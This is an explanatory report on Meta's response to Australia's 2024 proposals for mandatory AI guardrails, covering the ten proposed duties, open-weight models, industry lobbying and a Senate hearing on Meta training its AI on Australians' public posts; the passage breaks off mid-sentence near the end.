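# Meta's 2024 submission on Australia's proposed mandatory AI guardrails

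## What the September 2024 proposals paper would have required

In September 2024, the Australian government proposed ten legal duties for organisations that build or use high-risk AI. Meta's submission responded to this plan, which would have covered general-purpose models such as Meta's Llama models. Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Google all opposed classing every general-purpose model as high-risk, according to *Australia*, SOMO's account of technology lobbying. SOMO is a Dutch research group critical of the industry. The government dropped the plan in December 2025.

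### From discussion paper to proposals paper

The plan grew out of a public consultation that Ed Husic, then Minister for Industry and Science, held from 1 June to 4 August 2023. The discussion paper, *Safe and responsible AI*, surveyed existing rules in Australia and overseas and looked for gaps in them. It outlined a risk-based approach, under which the rules get stricter as the risk of harm rises, and tied high risk to impacts that were "systemic, irreversible or perpetual". Its two examples were surgical robots and self-driving cars.

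The Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (January 2024) reported broad agreement among respondents that voluntary commitments from companies were not enough for systems capable of causing harm. Industry groups mostly wanted the government to strengthen existing laws, while consumer and academic groups were more likely to want new ones. Some respondents also doubted that a risk-based scheme could work for general-purpose models, because nobody can classify a risk they have not foreseen.

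The government accepted that existing laws probably did not do enough to prevent AI harms before they happened. It committed to considering mandatory safeguards for high-risk settings and, separately, obligations for "frontier or general-purpose models" (frontier models are the most capable at a given time). Overseas companies make most of these models, but Australian businesses can build them into their own products. In *Action to help ensure AI is safe and responsible*, Husic grouped the possible requirements under testing, transparency and accountability, and the later proposal kept those headings.

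A temporary group of experts in law, ethics and technology then advised the government on the options. On 5 September 2024 Husic released the resulting paper, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), usually called the proposals paper. It contained 16 questions for the public, and Husic (2024), in *The Albanese Government acts to make AI safer*, set a deadline of 4 October for responses.

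The department argued that new rules were needed because many existing Australian laws place obligations on the businesses that use AI rather than those that develop it, and tend to deal with harm after it has occurred. The guardrails would have applied before a system reached the market, much as Australia requires safety checks on medicines and medical devices before sale. They would have added to existing privacy, copyright and consumer law without replacing it.

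### Two routes to high-risk status

Under the first route, an AI system would count as high-risk because of what people were going to do with it, or could foreseeably do with it. The department proposed that organisations assess a use against five kinds of possible harm:

- unjustified harm to a person's human rights
- harm to a person's physical or mental health or safety
- adverse legal effects on a person, defamation, or something similarly significant
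- harm to groups of people, or to the collective rights of cultural groups
- harm to the Australian economy, society, environment or rule of law as a whole

Under a sixth principle, an organisation would assess how severe and extensive the harm would be by considering who could be harmed, how many people, how likely the harm was, and how well any countermeasures worked.

Some worked examples show which systems might have counted as high-risk. Software that scans CVs and decides whether an applicant suits a job would be high-risk, since it affects access to work and may discriminate. An automated rostering system could be high-risk if, for instance, it ignored an employee's caring duties. Software that fills in payroll forms from attendance data probably would not be high-risk, and facial recognition that unlocks its owner's phone would not necessarily be either.

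The European Union's AI Act and a bill then before Canada's parliament both relied on lists of high-risk uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement. The Australian department proposed principles instead, because a list can include harmless uses and may fit new technology badly, but it asked respondents whether they would prefer a list. It also asked whether Australia should ban some uses outright, and it proposed to handle defence and national security separately.

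The second route covered general-purpose AI models, regardless of how they were used. Adapting the Canadian bill's definition, the department defined these as models "capable of being used, or capable of being adapted for use," for many purposes, whether directly or as part of other systems. Large language models, which power chatbots, fit this definition. The department reasoned that such models can end up in settings their makers never planned for, so by the time a particular harm becomes foreseeable, it may be too late to prevent it.

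The department proposed applying the guardrails to all general-purpose models, although an earlier passage in the paper described the second category as covering only "advanced, highly-capable" ones. In its consultation questions, the department asked whether the guardrails should apply to every general-purpose model. It also asked how to identify a high-risk one, suggesting advice from a scientific panel or a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOPS, a measure of the computing power behind a model. The department also invited views on whether general-purpose models needed only some of the guardrails, or different ones.

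Other governments had taken different approaches to general-purpose models. Canada's bill covered all of them. The EU set minimum duties for all of them and added more for those that posed "systemic risk", and a United States executive order required reports only on models above certain thresholds.

### Developers and deployers

The department split the duties between two roles. A developer designs, builds, trains, adapts or combines AI models and applications. A deployer supplies or uses an AI system to provide a product or service, inside its own organisation or to the public. One company can be both. People who only use the finished product would have had no duties under the guardrails.

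The boundary between developer and deployer was unsettled because the definition of a developer included anyone who adapts a model. A business that fine-tunes an existing model (trains it further for a particular purpose) might therefore take on a developer's duties. The department asked how much a deployer should be able to change before that happened. It pointed to the EU rule, which treats a company as the developer once it substantially modifies a high-risk system or offers the system under its own name.

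The department aimed to give each duty to whoever could best deal with the risk. Developers can see the training data and change the model, but deployers often can do neither.

### The ten guardrails

Nine of the ten guardrails would have placed duties on both developers and deployers. The seventh, on complaints, fell on deployers alone.

| Guardrail | Developers would have to | Deployers would have to |
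|---|---|---|
| 1. Accountability | Publish their governance policies, lines of responsibility and plan for complying with the rules; document staff training | Publish their own accountability process, including who oversees the system in use |
| 2. Risk management | Identify risks and reduce them, including the underlying risks of a general-purpose model | Follow the developer's instructions, manage the risks of their own use and watch for new ones |
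| 3. Data and security | Check the quality of training and test data, trace where it came from and store it securely | Do the same for any data they add |
| 4. Testing and monitoring | Test the model against measures suited to its purpose, then keep monitoring and refining the system | Monitor the system in operation for new risks |
| 5. Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand it, oversee it and step in | Give the people in charge of it the skills to do so |
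| 6. Informing people | Build in ways to label AI-generated content, where technically feasible | Tell people when AI makes decisions about them or when they are dealing with AI; label AI-generated content as best they can |
| 7. Challenge and complaint | (no duty) | Set up an internal process for complaints from people whom the system has harmed |
| 8. Openness along the supply chain | Tell deployers what the model can do, where it falls short and what risks it carries | Report incidents and new risks to the developer |
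| 9. Records | Keep technical records of data, design, training and testing | Keep records of how they deploy and use the system |
| 10. Conformity assessment | Check and certify compliance before anyone deploys the system | Possibly repeat the assessment if retraining or other changes affect compliance |

Several of these duties went further for general-purpose models. The second guardrail would have required their developers to address the risks of every use they could foresee clients making of the model, while each client assessed only its own use. The fourth would have required them to carry out adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to draw out dangerous behaviour. The ninth would also have required any organisation training a large, state-of-the-art model with potentially dangerous emergent capabilities to disclose the training run to the Australian government. The department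 took that idea from the US executive order, reasoning that the computing power used to train a model is a fair predictor of its risk.

The third guardrail would have required organisations to obtain their data legally, disclose its sources and keep child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images out of training sets. The Attorney-General's Department, which was already consulting on copyright and AI, was to consider how this would fit with copyright law. The eighth guardrail included a related duty to describe a model's data sources to deployers, but the rules would have had to take account of trade secrets and commercially sensitive information.

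The department allowed for practical limits in some of its requirements. Constant human supervision can defeat the purpose of automation, so a developer could instead design a system whose decisions a person could later review and reverse. The duty to label AI-generated content would have required only best efforts, because watermarks (hidden signals that identify such content) were still unreliable. The department also asked how to reduce the burden on small and medium-sized businesses, and suggested simpler record-keeping for them.

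The proposals paper left much of the tenth guardrail undecided, including who would carry out the assessment. It could be the developer itself, an outside firm or a public body, depending partly on whether Australia had enough qualified people. An organisation that passed would receive a certificate it could show to the public, and would have to repeat the assessment periodically.

### Open-weight models

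Training an AI model sets the values of its parameters, or weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests over the internet through an application programming interface, so the developer can change the model or cut off access. Others publish the weights, producing an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and modify. Meta releases its Llama models this way and calls them "open source", as it did in comments to a US government agency in March 2024 (Meta 2024). In ordinary software, "open source" implies access to everything needed to rebuild a program, but the makers of open-weight models often do not release their training data.

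The proposals paper dealt briefly with publicly released models, which it called "open source", and offered them no exemption. The department observed that deployers can adapt these models for their own purposes, which changes how much control developers and deployers each have and might affect the best way to apply the guardrails. It asked for advice on what obligations each group should have. It also wanted a definition of "open source" strict enough to prevent "open-washing", where a company uses the label to escape regulation.

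The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, had already registered an industry standard in June 2024 with specific obligations for platforms that distribute open-source machine learning models. That standard covered only the worst illegal content, such as child sexual exploitation and pro-terror material.

### Three ways to make the guardrails law

The department set out three possible legal forms for the guardrails, with the advantages and drawbacks it saw in each, but did not choose one.

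The first option was to write the guardrails into each sector's existing laws as those laws came up for review. Businesses and regulators already know those laws, so this would cause the least disruption. But it could be slow and uneven, since some regulators might give AI a low priority, and checks before release would be possible only where a law already allowed them.

The second option was a framework law. Parliament would define high-risk AI and the guardrails in a single act, but those provisions would have no force until Parliament amended other laws to refer to them. Existing regulators would then enforce the guardrails with their existing penalties. Definitions would be consistent across the economy, but the duties might still not apply to developers if the older laws did not cover them.

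The third option was a new AI Act, with duties enforceable in their own right and an independent regulator, either a new body or an existing one with wider powers. The department expected this option to cover developers directly and leave the fewest gaps, but it risked duplicating existing rules. To limit that risk, the department looked to the Canadian bill, which left out areas such as medical devices where other laws already gave similar protection.

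### The Voluntary AI Safety Standard

Any of these options would take time to legislate, so the government published interim voluntary guardrails on the same day as the proposals paper, as Bloch and Orban (2024) noted in *Moving towards responsible AI*, written for clients of the law firm Allens. These guardrails, set out in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024), took effect immediately. They were meant for organisations throughout the AI supply chain, whereas the mandatory guardrails would have applied only to high-risk AI.

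The voluntary standard also has ten guardrails, and the first nine closely follow the mandatory ones. The tenth replaces the conformity assessment with a recommendation that organisations engage with the people their systems affect and evaluate their needs, with attention to safety, diversity, inclusion and fairness. The department intended organisations to prepare for formal assessment through the other voluntary steps, such as better record-keeping.

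## What Meta told the government, and how its arguments hold up

The text of Meta's submission was inaccessible, so this account relies on SOMO's article on technology lobbying. According to SOMO, the Digital Industry Group Inc. (DIGI), an industry body to which Meta belongs, strongly recommended that the government not class every general-purpose model as high-risk. DIGI asked for more regulatory analysis and for voluntary measures to be considered too. SOMO says this approach "echoes" that of Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google.

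This is enough to conclude that Meta objected to the blanket treatment of general-purpose models. But SOMO doesn't date the submission, quote it or list any of its recommendations, so it is unclear whether Meta opposed binding rules altogether.

### Meta's position in other consultations

Meta's other statements suggest that it accepted some binding rules, at least in principle. In a March submission to a New South Wales parliamentary inquiry, Meta (2024) argued that Australia's privacy, consumer, copyright and discrimination laws already covered most AI risks. It wanted any new rules to focus on sensitive uses, such as decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. It said legal requirements on auditing, transparency, explanation and appeal should apply only to "AI applications that pose a high risk". This position is close to the first route in the proposals paper, which was based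 on how people use a system. Meta also wanted providers to assess risks themselves except in exceptional, high-risk circumstances, and to count benefits as well as risks.

Meta (2024) also told the eSafety Commissioner that it shared the objectives of the draft industry standards on the worst illegal content, but this does not mean it endorsed the duties in them.

By June 2025 Meta was telling the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, that it "fully" supported risk-based AI regulation. Meta's *Submission to the Productivity Commission's Harnessing data and digital technology inquiry* (2025) cited four sets of pledges as examples of compatible frameworks, including the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments and the White House commitments. All four are voluntary, so Meta's statement of support is little evidence of which legal duties it would accept.

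### The other submissions

The consultation drew over 300 submissions, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Published responses*. The government had published 275 of them by 17 October, according to *Taking responsibility* (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, 2024), written for the law firm MinterEllison.

Swan (2024) reported in the Sydney Morning Herald article *Time-Consuming and Costly* that most respondents wanted the government to act on high-risk AI but disagreed about the legal form. Human rights organisations, media companies, many academic institutions and the union for journalists and performers favoured a standalone AI Act. The union said generative AI was already being used to steal its members' work. The consumer body ACCAN also wanted an independent, well-resourced regulator (ACCAN, *Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk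 Settings*, 2024). The Australian Academy of Science supported an Act and called for investment in Australia's own AI capabilities (*Submission—AI guardrails in high-risk settings*, 2024).

Atlassian, the four largest banks and the Technology Council of Australia took the other side, telling the government that a new regulator would be slow and costly to set up and would isolate expertise in one agency. Amazon and National Australia Bank were among dozens of companies that wanted the government to focus on specific high-risk uses, according to *Australian AI Act* (McGuire, 2024). *Google warns of regulatory burden, rejects standalone AI law in Australia* (Sinha, 2025) reported that Google warned of a heavier regulatory burden on an "already-stretched economy".

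A group could oppose a standalone Act and still support binding rules, since the department's other two options would also have created enforceable duties. The Australian Information Industry Association's *Submission on Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High-Risk AI Settings* (2024), for example, supported clear, risk-based regulation provided it stayed flexible.

The Productivity Commission's *Regulating AI in high-risk settings* (2024) concentrated on how to define high-risk AI and which legal option to choose.

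### SOMO's account of the lobbying

SOMO describes a campaign that went well beyond written submissions. In August 2024, shortly before the proposals paper came out, Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, spoke at an Australian National University event, warning against over-regulation, and met policymakers. In July 2025 OpenAI presented an economic plan for Australia to an audience that included senior officials and elected representatives.

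Industry bodies gave the companies other ways to reach the government. Besides DIGI, Meta belonged to the Information Technology Industry Council, the Business Council of Australia and the Australian Digital Alliance, all of which SOMO lists among the groups active on the guardrails. Meta also supports the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank. In *Comments to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources* (Omaar, 2024), the foundation's Center for Data Innovation urged the government to define objectives for each sector before imposing guardrails. The foundation told SOMO that it keeps full editorial control and does not lobby at its funders' request.

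SOMO's article draws partly on interviews with three critics of the industry, two of them unnamed. It documents access, shared funding and similar arguments, but this evidence does not show how much the lobbying influenced ministers, and it has no bearing on whether the arguments were right.

### Should every general-purpose model count as high-risk?

The argument against the blanket category is that a model's risk depends on how people use it. The same language model can suggest recipes or summarise a patient's medical history, and only the second use can put someone's health at risk. Meta told the New South Wales inquiry that rules should focus on uses of AI rather than on the technology itself. DIGI told SOMO that the proposed definition would "inadvertently capture" low-risk applications such as customer service chatbots. A shop whose chatbot ran on Llama could have been classed as a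 deployer of high-risk AI and had to keep records and set up a complaints process, even if the chatbot only answered questions about delivery times.

The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an independent research group, argued in the same consultation that the guardrails should be stronger and cover all general-purpose models. It pointed to models that could help people develop chemical or biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or produce child sexual abuse material. Rules based on use work poorly against these dangers, because a person who wants a model for one of these purposes will not register it as a high-risk use or assess the harm. Only the developer can test for the danger before the model reaches that person.

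Meta's own practice supports this reply. In its March 2024 comments to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the US agency that was studying open-weight models, Meta said that over 350 people had tested Llama 2 for dangerous behaviour and that it had tested whether the model could help produce nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons. It did this before release, when there was no particular use to assess. Meta also told the agency that responsible development of foundation models (large models that others build on) should include risk assessments and "minimum guardrails", and that all developers of these models should have the same baseline privacy duties.

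Some model-level duties are therefore hard to argue against, but the Center's examples do not justify applying the full set to every model. The examples concern dangerous capabilities, while the department's definition set no minimum level of capability and would have covered a small, dated language model as well as the most advanced one. Similar criticism also came from outside industry. *Mandatory Guardrails*, which summarises a submission urging Australia to be "courageous" and shape global behaviour, warned that a single set of guardrails for all models, developers and deployers would probably regulate too much, too little, or both.

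The department had already asked about computing thresholds and about applying only some of the guardrails to general-purpose models. Either change would have addressed much of DIGI's objection. A threshold would exempt small models, but a shop's chatbot built on a large model would still be covered unless the law also separated the developer's duties from the shop's.

### Would prescriptive rules hold back innovation?

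Meta objects to prescriptive rules partly on scientific grounds. It told the NTIA that researchers did not yet agree on how to measure some AI risks, so governments that required particular tests would lock in unreliable measures that would soon be out of date. If each country chose different tests, nobody could compare the safety of two models. In New South Wales, Meta argued that a law should state the required outcome and let companies work out how to achieve it.

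The cost of testing adds to the problem, especially for smaller developers. An Australian start-up with a modest language model could not assemble hundreds of testers, as Meta could for Llama 2. Meta told the NTIA that adversarial testing is expensive and limited by the range of experts doing it, and that governments should not necessarily require it for all foundation models. The fourth guardrail would have required it for every general-purpose model.

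The proposals paper was less prescriptive than this criticism implies. It named no benchmark and asked developers to test against measures suited to the system's purpose, which is close to the kind of rule Meta recommended. The conformity assessment created more uncertainty. An assessor needs some standard to certify against, and if the standard is vague, firms cannot know in advance whether they will pass. Meta's argument is persuasive on this point, but it is a better argument for phasing in the assessment as standards develop than for having no duties at all.

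The economic evidence is weaker. DIGI cited an estimate that AI could add $170 billion to $600 billion a year to Australia's GDP by 2030. According to SOMO, Microsoft paid for the research. The government had quoted the same range in its January 2024 interim response, and Meta then quoted the government in its New South Wales submission. Meta commissioned a Deloitte study that later put the potential benefit at US$53 billion to US$127 billion by 2034.

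These are estimates of what Australia might gain by adopting AI. Meta's argument depends on how much of that gain the guardrails would have prevented, which the estimates do not show. The Deloitte study also found that Australia had the lowest rate of AI adoption among six Asia-Pacific economies, at a time when no mandatory guardrails were in force. Uncertainty about future rules might have discouraged some firms, but other causes must have mattered too.

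### Can a company that releases its weights meet the duties?

This argument is the most distinctive part of the case for a company like Meta, but SOMO's account contains no direct evidence that Meta made it in Australia. Meta did describe the difficulty in detail to the NTIA. It explained that once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer cannot issue patches as it would for ordinary software. Meta knew of no technical way to regain control that capable and determined people could not overcome.

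Several guardrails assume that developers have more control than this. Developers would have had to keep monitoring and refining their systems, but they cannot observe a model running on somebody else's computers. Many users run models themselves for this reason, and Meta gave the example of medical models that hospitals can run locally so that clinical data never leaves the building. Meta either could not meet a duty to monitor every copy of Llama, or could meet it only if the copies reported back, which these users want to avoid.

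But the loss of control can also justify stricter duties before release, because a company cannot undo the decision to publish a model's weights. Meta applied similar reasoning to its own practice when it told the NTIA that it concentrates on assessment before release because it cannot recall a model afterwards. It said it had declined to release some systems, and it limited access to Audiobox, an audio generator, over concerns about voice impersonation.

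Meta answered that regulators should look at marginal risk, the danger an open model adds to what closed models and older technology already make possible. For instance, criminals wrote phishing emails long before language models, and thieves can steal the weights of a closed model. This comparison is sensible, and it guards against blaming open models for every harm that involves AI. But open and closed releases are still not equivalent, because a closed model's weights may never be stolen, whereas an open release always makes them public. Marginal risk also depends on timing. The first open model with a dangerous new ability could add a great deal of risk, while a later model with similar abilities may add almost none.

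Meta also argued that openness makes models safer, because outsiders find faults that a company's own staff would miss. It had tracked dozens of bug reports and requests from developers using Llama 2, which led to changes in the next generation of models and in its safety tools. That is a real benefit, although existing users get the improvements only if they install them.

Evidence from 2025 supports both sides. To show the benefits of open models, Meta pointed the Productivity Commission to a Linux Foundation study that Meta had commissioned. The study found that 89% of organisations using AI used open-source AI in some form, and that two-thirds of those surveyed believed it was cheaper to deploy than proprietary models. Smaller businesses adopted it at a higher rate than larger ones. The study also said companies would have to spend 3.5 times more without open source, but that figure is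 for open-source software in general, not AI models. The survey results are good evidence that businesses value open models, but they do not measure misuse.

In February 2025, Meta published a framework for deciding whether to develop and release its most advanced models. AGORA's *Meta Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, describes how the framework uses threat modelling and testing to address catastrophic outcomes. The framework acknowledged that some models may be too dangerous to release, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025). The Center, a US advocacy group, welcomed this but found worrying omissions and ambiguities, and noted that Meta had already promised at the Seoul AI summit to set such limits. The framework is evidence of what Meta considers possible, but it doesn't measure how often open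 models cause harm. Still, accepting that a model could be too dangerous to release is hard to reconcile with the view that the law should look only at how models are used.

The EU's AI Act offers one compromise by exempting developers of free and open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

### An illustration: drafting hospital discharge notes

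A hypothetical case shows how the duties might have been divided. An Australian firm downloads Llama and fine-tunes it on past discharge notes, the summaries hospitals send to a patient's family doctor. A hospital buys the fine-tuned model and runs it on its own servers, and a doctor checks each note it drafts before signing it.

The system could have been high-risk by either route, because it is built on a general-purpose model and a wrong dose in a note could injure someone. Meta would be a developer, and the firm probably would be too, because it adapted the model. The hospital would be a deployer.

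| Duty | What Meta could do | What the firm could do | What the hospital could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Describe the sources of Llama's training data and how it filtered them | Check the quality of the discharge notes and its legal right to use them | Check any records it supplies |
| Testing | Test Llama for general dangers before release | Test the fine-tuned system for missing drugs, wrong doses and invented diagnoses | Run a trial and record the errors its doctors correct |
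| Supply-chain information | Publish Llama's known limits and risks | Pass these on, with its own test results and instructions | Report errors to the firm |
| Conformity assessment | Certify the original model at most | Certify the finished system, relying on Meta's documents for the original model | Check the certificate, and reassess if it changes the system |

The firm would do most of the work but would depend on Meta for some of it. It could examine its own discharge notes but not the data behind Llama, since Meta does not publish its training datasets. Meta told the NTIA that being forced to give third parties access to those datasets would greatly increase privacy risks. That is a reasonable objection to handing over the data, but under the proposed guardrail developers would disclose their data sources, which a company can do without releasing anybody's personal information.

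Responsibility for testing is easier to divide. Meta could not test for errors in discharge notes, because it would never see the fine-tuned system and might not know that it existed. The firm could not rely on Meta's general safety tools either. In the model card for Llama 4, excerpted in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, Meta tells developers to add protections such as Llama Guard, a filter trained to detect certain kinds of harmful content. Such a filter would not catch a note that leaves out a patient's blood thinner, because nothing in the text is offensive or dangerous. Only the firm and the hospital could look for that mistake, and once the system was in use, only the hospital would see the drafts.

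If the hospital found a recurring fault, it could tell the firm, which could retrain its version or report the problem to Meta. Meta might fix the problem only in a later version of Llama. The firm would then have to fine-tune and test its system again, and perhaps repeat the conformity assessment.

Meta could therefore fairly have objected to having to monitor the hospital's system or certify the finished product. But it could have met the duties to test Llama before release, describe its data and publish its limits. In 2024 it said it already did much of this testing and documentation. Exempting Meta from those duties too would leave a small firm to vouch for a model it had not trained and could not fully inspect.

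## The Senate inquiry into Meta's training on Australians' public posts

While the department was still taking submissions on the guardrails, a Senate committee questioned Meta in public about the data it used to train its AI. The Senate had set up the committee in March 2024 to examine the opportunities and risks of AI for Australia. Its chair was Tony Sheldon of the governing Labor Party, and its deputy chair was David Shoebridge of the Greens. The committee received 245 public submissions and held six public hearings, according to its final report, *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024). Meta appeared at the last hearing, in Canberra on 11 September, six days after Husic released the proposals paper.

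### What Meta confirmed at the hearing

Melinda Claybaugh, Meta's director of global privacy policy, and Simon Milner, its vice-president of public policy for Asia Pacific, gave evidence. Sheldon asked whether Meta had trained its AI on Australians' posts from as far back as 2007. Claybaugh replied "we have not done that", according to RNZ's *Facebook admits to scraping every Australian adult user's public photos and posts*. She answered "Correct" when Shoebridge then put it to her that Meta had taken the photos and text from every public Facebook and Instagram post since 2007, unless the user had deliberately made them private.

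The two answers may have been less contradictory than they sound. According to the Albany Advertiser's *Meta executives confirm tech giant scraping public data since 2007*, Claybaugh first denied that Meta took material from people's profiles, then clarified that it did collect whatever they had set to public. Dudley-Nicholson's *Privacy law calls as Meta admits farming Aussie photos* reported that Meta used this material to train Llama and Meta AI, the assistant built into its apps.

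Claybaugh said Meta did not train on data from the accounts of people under 18. Under questioning, she confirmed that it did use photos of children that adults had posted publicly.

She could not say what happened to people's childhood posts once they turned 18, Lazzaro (2024) reports in the Fortune newsletter *Australian lawmakers force Meta to admit only regulation will force it to...*. She also said that users could keep their posts out of future training by making their accounts private, but could not withdraw what Meta had already used.

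### Why Europeans had an opt-out

The senators asked why Meta let users in Europe opt out of AI training but gave Australians no such option. Claybaugh answered that there was an unresolved legal question in Europe about how existing privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), applied to AI training. Meta had paused the launch of its AI products in the European Union in June 2024 because of this uncertainty. Claybaugh said the opt-out was "specific to Europe", and Meta did not plan to extend it to Australia.

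Meta's representatives also confirmed that Australians had no blanket opt-out because no Australian law required one, according to InnovationAus' *Meta admits scraping Australian users' posts to train AI*. A Meta spokesperson then told Lazzaro that people could delete personal information from their chats with Meta AI and, depending on where they lived, could object to training under local privacy law. Australians could only delete information from their chats, which had no effect on their public posts.

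### Meta's defence and the senators' objection

Meta argued that it used only what people had chosen to make public, and that anyone who disliked this could change their settings. Claybaugh described the material as "publicly, widely accessible data".

Milner added that training on more local information could reduce bias in AI. He conceded that Meta's privacy policy, at 20,000 words, was onerous to read, but said that asking people to opt in every time would be "extremely annoying for most people". That is a fair objection to constant consent requests, but it doesn't apply to an opt-out like the European one, which would bother only people who looked for it.

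Sheldon objected that nobody who uploaded a family photo in 2007 could have agreed to its use, 17 years later, in a technology that did not exist at the time. When the committee asked Claybaugh whether such a user could have knowingly consented, she replied, "I can't speak to what people did or did not know."

The objection is strongest for old posts and for photos of children. Someone who made a post public in 2007 was choosing who could see it and had no reason to think about AI, and a child in a parent's photo made no choice. Meta's defence works better for adults who post publicly today and know about the training. But even they can stay out of the training data only by giving up their public audience, which is a problem for musicians and small businesses who post publicly to be found.

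None of this shows that Meta broke Australian law, and Sheldon did not claim that it had. "If our privacy laws allow this, they need to be changed," he said.

### The committee's findings on Meta's answers

The committee sent Meta further written questions on 27 September and received the answers on 24 October. In *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia*, a chapter of its final report, the committee called the answers "opaque" and made the same complaint about Amazon and Google. Meta confirmed that it had used public posts dating back to 2007. It did not say whether it had also used content from Messenger and WhatsApp, its private messaging services, or what happened to posts by users who had since turned 18.

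The committee complained that Meta had not answered questions about parents' photos of their children either. This can only be true of Meta's written answers, since Dudley-Nicholson and Lazzaro both reported that Claybaugh had confirmed at the hearing that Meta used such photos.

All three companies justified their use of customers' data by pointing to their privacy policies and terms of use. The committee described most of this use as opt-out, but noted that people would have to read the policies to learn they could refuse. It cited a study that found an average Australian would need 46 hours a month to read every privacy policy they came across. For Meta's Australian users, opting out presumably meant making their posts private.

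The companies pointed to robots.txt for material from the wider web. This is a file that website owners can use to ask automated programs not to collect their pages. A newspaper can use it to protect its articles, but Facebook users cannot use it for their own posts, because Meta runs the site.

The committee concluded that there was a "glaring absence of transparency" among developers of general-purpose models. Part of its evidence was the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford University scorecard that rates models on 100 indicators. In the May 2024 edition, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 49, Google's Gemini 47 and Amazon's Titan 41. The committee gave no score for Llama, so these figures support its complaint about the industry more than the one about Meta.

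It also gave the "non-consensual scraping of personal and private information" as one reason the AI Act it recommended should name general-purpose models as high-risk. But none of its 13 recommendations would have given people a right to keep their posts out of training. The only one that directly addressed the Privacy Act was about automated decisions, and included a right to ask how such a decision was made.

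### Books and other creative works

The committee also asked Meta whether it trained its AI on copyrighted work without permission or payment. Meta replied that it used too much data to document each item, and that it could not know for certain whether a particular piece of public data was under copyright. By then, Meta faced numerous lawsuits in the United States for training on a database of more than 200,000 pirated books, up to 18,000 of them Australian, according to *Impacts of AI on industry, business and workers*, another chapter of the final report.

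That is believable for billions of web pages, many of which have no reliable information about who owns them, but much less so for books. A developer knows which collections it has downloaded, and a published book normally lists its author and publisher.

Google, Amazon and Meta had argued that using Australian content benefited the country because AI would then represent Australian culture. The committee called this argument "farcical" and said companies wanting to support Australian creators should start by licensing their work. It repeatedly described the practice as theft, but accepted that the legal questions were complex and said only that the practice should be unlawful if it was not already.

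Three of its recommendations dealt with creators' works:

- The government should keep consulting creators through the Copyright and AI Reference Group, a forum run by the Attorney-General's Department.
- It should require developers to be open about the copyrighted works in their training data, and to license and pay for them.
- It should urgently consult on how to pay creators when companies sell AI-generated material that draws on their work.

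The Australian Government (2026) replied to the committee in March 2026 and confirmed that it was not considering a text and data mining exception, which would have let developers copy works for training without the owners' permission. The Attorney-General's Department had consulted the reference group on licensing, the copyright status of AI-generated material and cheaper enforcement, possibly through a small claims forum. The government did not commit to the disclosure duty the committee wanted. Without that duty, an author may never learn that a developer used her book, so a cheaper way to bring a claim would be of little use.

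### Meta's 2025 argument for using Australian posts

Meta set out its reasons more fully in its June 2025 submission to the Productivity Commission. It argued that generative models need large and varied collections of real data to avoid bias and use language accurately. Synthetic data could not replace real data, it said, because the AI model that generates it must first learn from something else. Documents such as Australian legislation may contain no personal information, but Meta said they do not show how people talk about culture, art or new trends, as posts on its services do. It said the posts also show how people use its products.

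This is a good case for training on some real Australian conversation, but it does not establish that Meta needs the posts of people who would rather refuse. Meta would have to show that an opt-out left it with too little data or made its models noticeably worse. It offered no figures on either, even though it had already offered an opt-out in Europe. The point about synthetic data is also limited, because although the first model in a chain must learn from real data, later models can learn partly from earlier models' output.

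Meta complained that recent developments were moving Australian privacy law "out of step with international norms" and discouraging investment in AI. It wanted the Privacy Act to keep setting general principles rather than detailed technical rules, and it opposed widening the definition of personal information to include what companies infer about people. It warned that broad consent requirements could hinder safety work, such as giving younger users age-appropriate experiences, because people could refuse or withdraw consent.

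Meta also asked the government to add innovation and economic interests to the Privacy Act's objectives, and to require the Privacy Commissioner to consider them. It recommended the same objectives for the GDPR, so it was asking Australia for a change that Europe had not yet made. This seems inconsistent with its appeal to international norms.

### The opt-out and privacy reform since the hearing

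It is unclear whether Australians can now opt out of having their public posts used to train Meta's AI. Meta said in September 2024 that they could not. Its 2025 submission described privacy settings, advertising controls and a way to delete information from chats with its AI, but no way to keep public posts out of training. The government's March 2026 response does not commit to requiring Meta to offer one.

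The first round of privacy reform, which Parliament passed in 2024, requires organisations covered by the Privacy Act to explain in their privacy policies how they use personal information in substantially automated decisions that affect people's rights or interests. The requirement starts on 10 December 2026. A bank that lets software refuse loans would probably have to disclose this. Training a language model on someone's holiday photos is not a decision about that person, so the new requirement does not appear to cover it.

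In March 2026, the Attorney-General was still working on broader reform through a modernised Privacy Act, which would make it easier to adopt technologies like AI while updating privacy protections. The government did not say whether people would gain a right to refuse the use of their data for AI training. The committee had supported a right to ask how an automated decision was made, and the government was considering this separately as part of its work on government services.

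### What the guardrails would have changed

The third, eighth and ninth guardrails, on data, openness and records, would have applied to Llama's training data. Meta would have had to name public Facebook and Instagram posts as a source, and it would have been harder for it to leave the question about Messenger and WhatsApp unanswered. Its argument that it could not document every item would have been weaker, since a company can name its sources without listing each post or book.

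If the Privacy Act allowed it, Meta could have complied with all ten guardrails and still trained Llama on a family's public photos without asking. The third guardrail would have required data to be collected legally but left other laws to decide what was legal. Privacy law would have determined whether Meta needed permission to use a post from 2007, whether it had to offer an opt-out, and whether a parent could effectively agree on a child's behalf. The complaints process in the seventh guardrail would probably not have helped people who simply objected to Meta training on their photos, because it was for people harmed by an AI system in use, and they might have had no such harm to report.

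## What became of the guardrails, November 2024 to December 2026

### The Senate committee's call for an AI Act

The Senate committee that had questioned Meta published its final report in November 2024. Its first three recommendations dealt with the guardrails. The committee wanted the government to:

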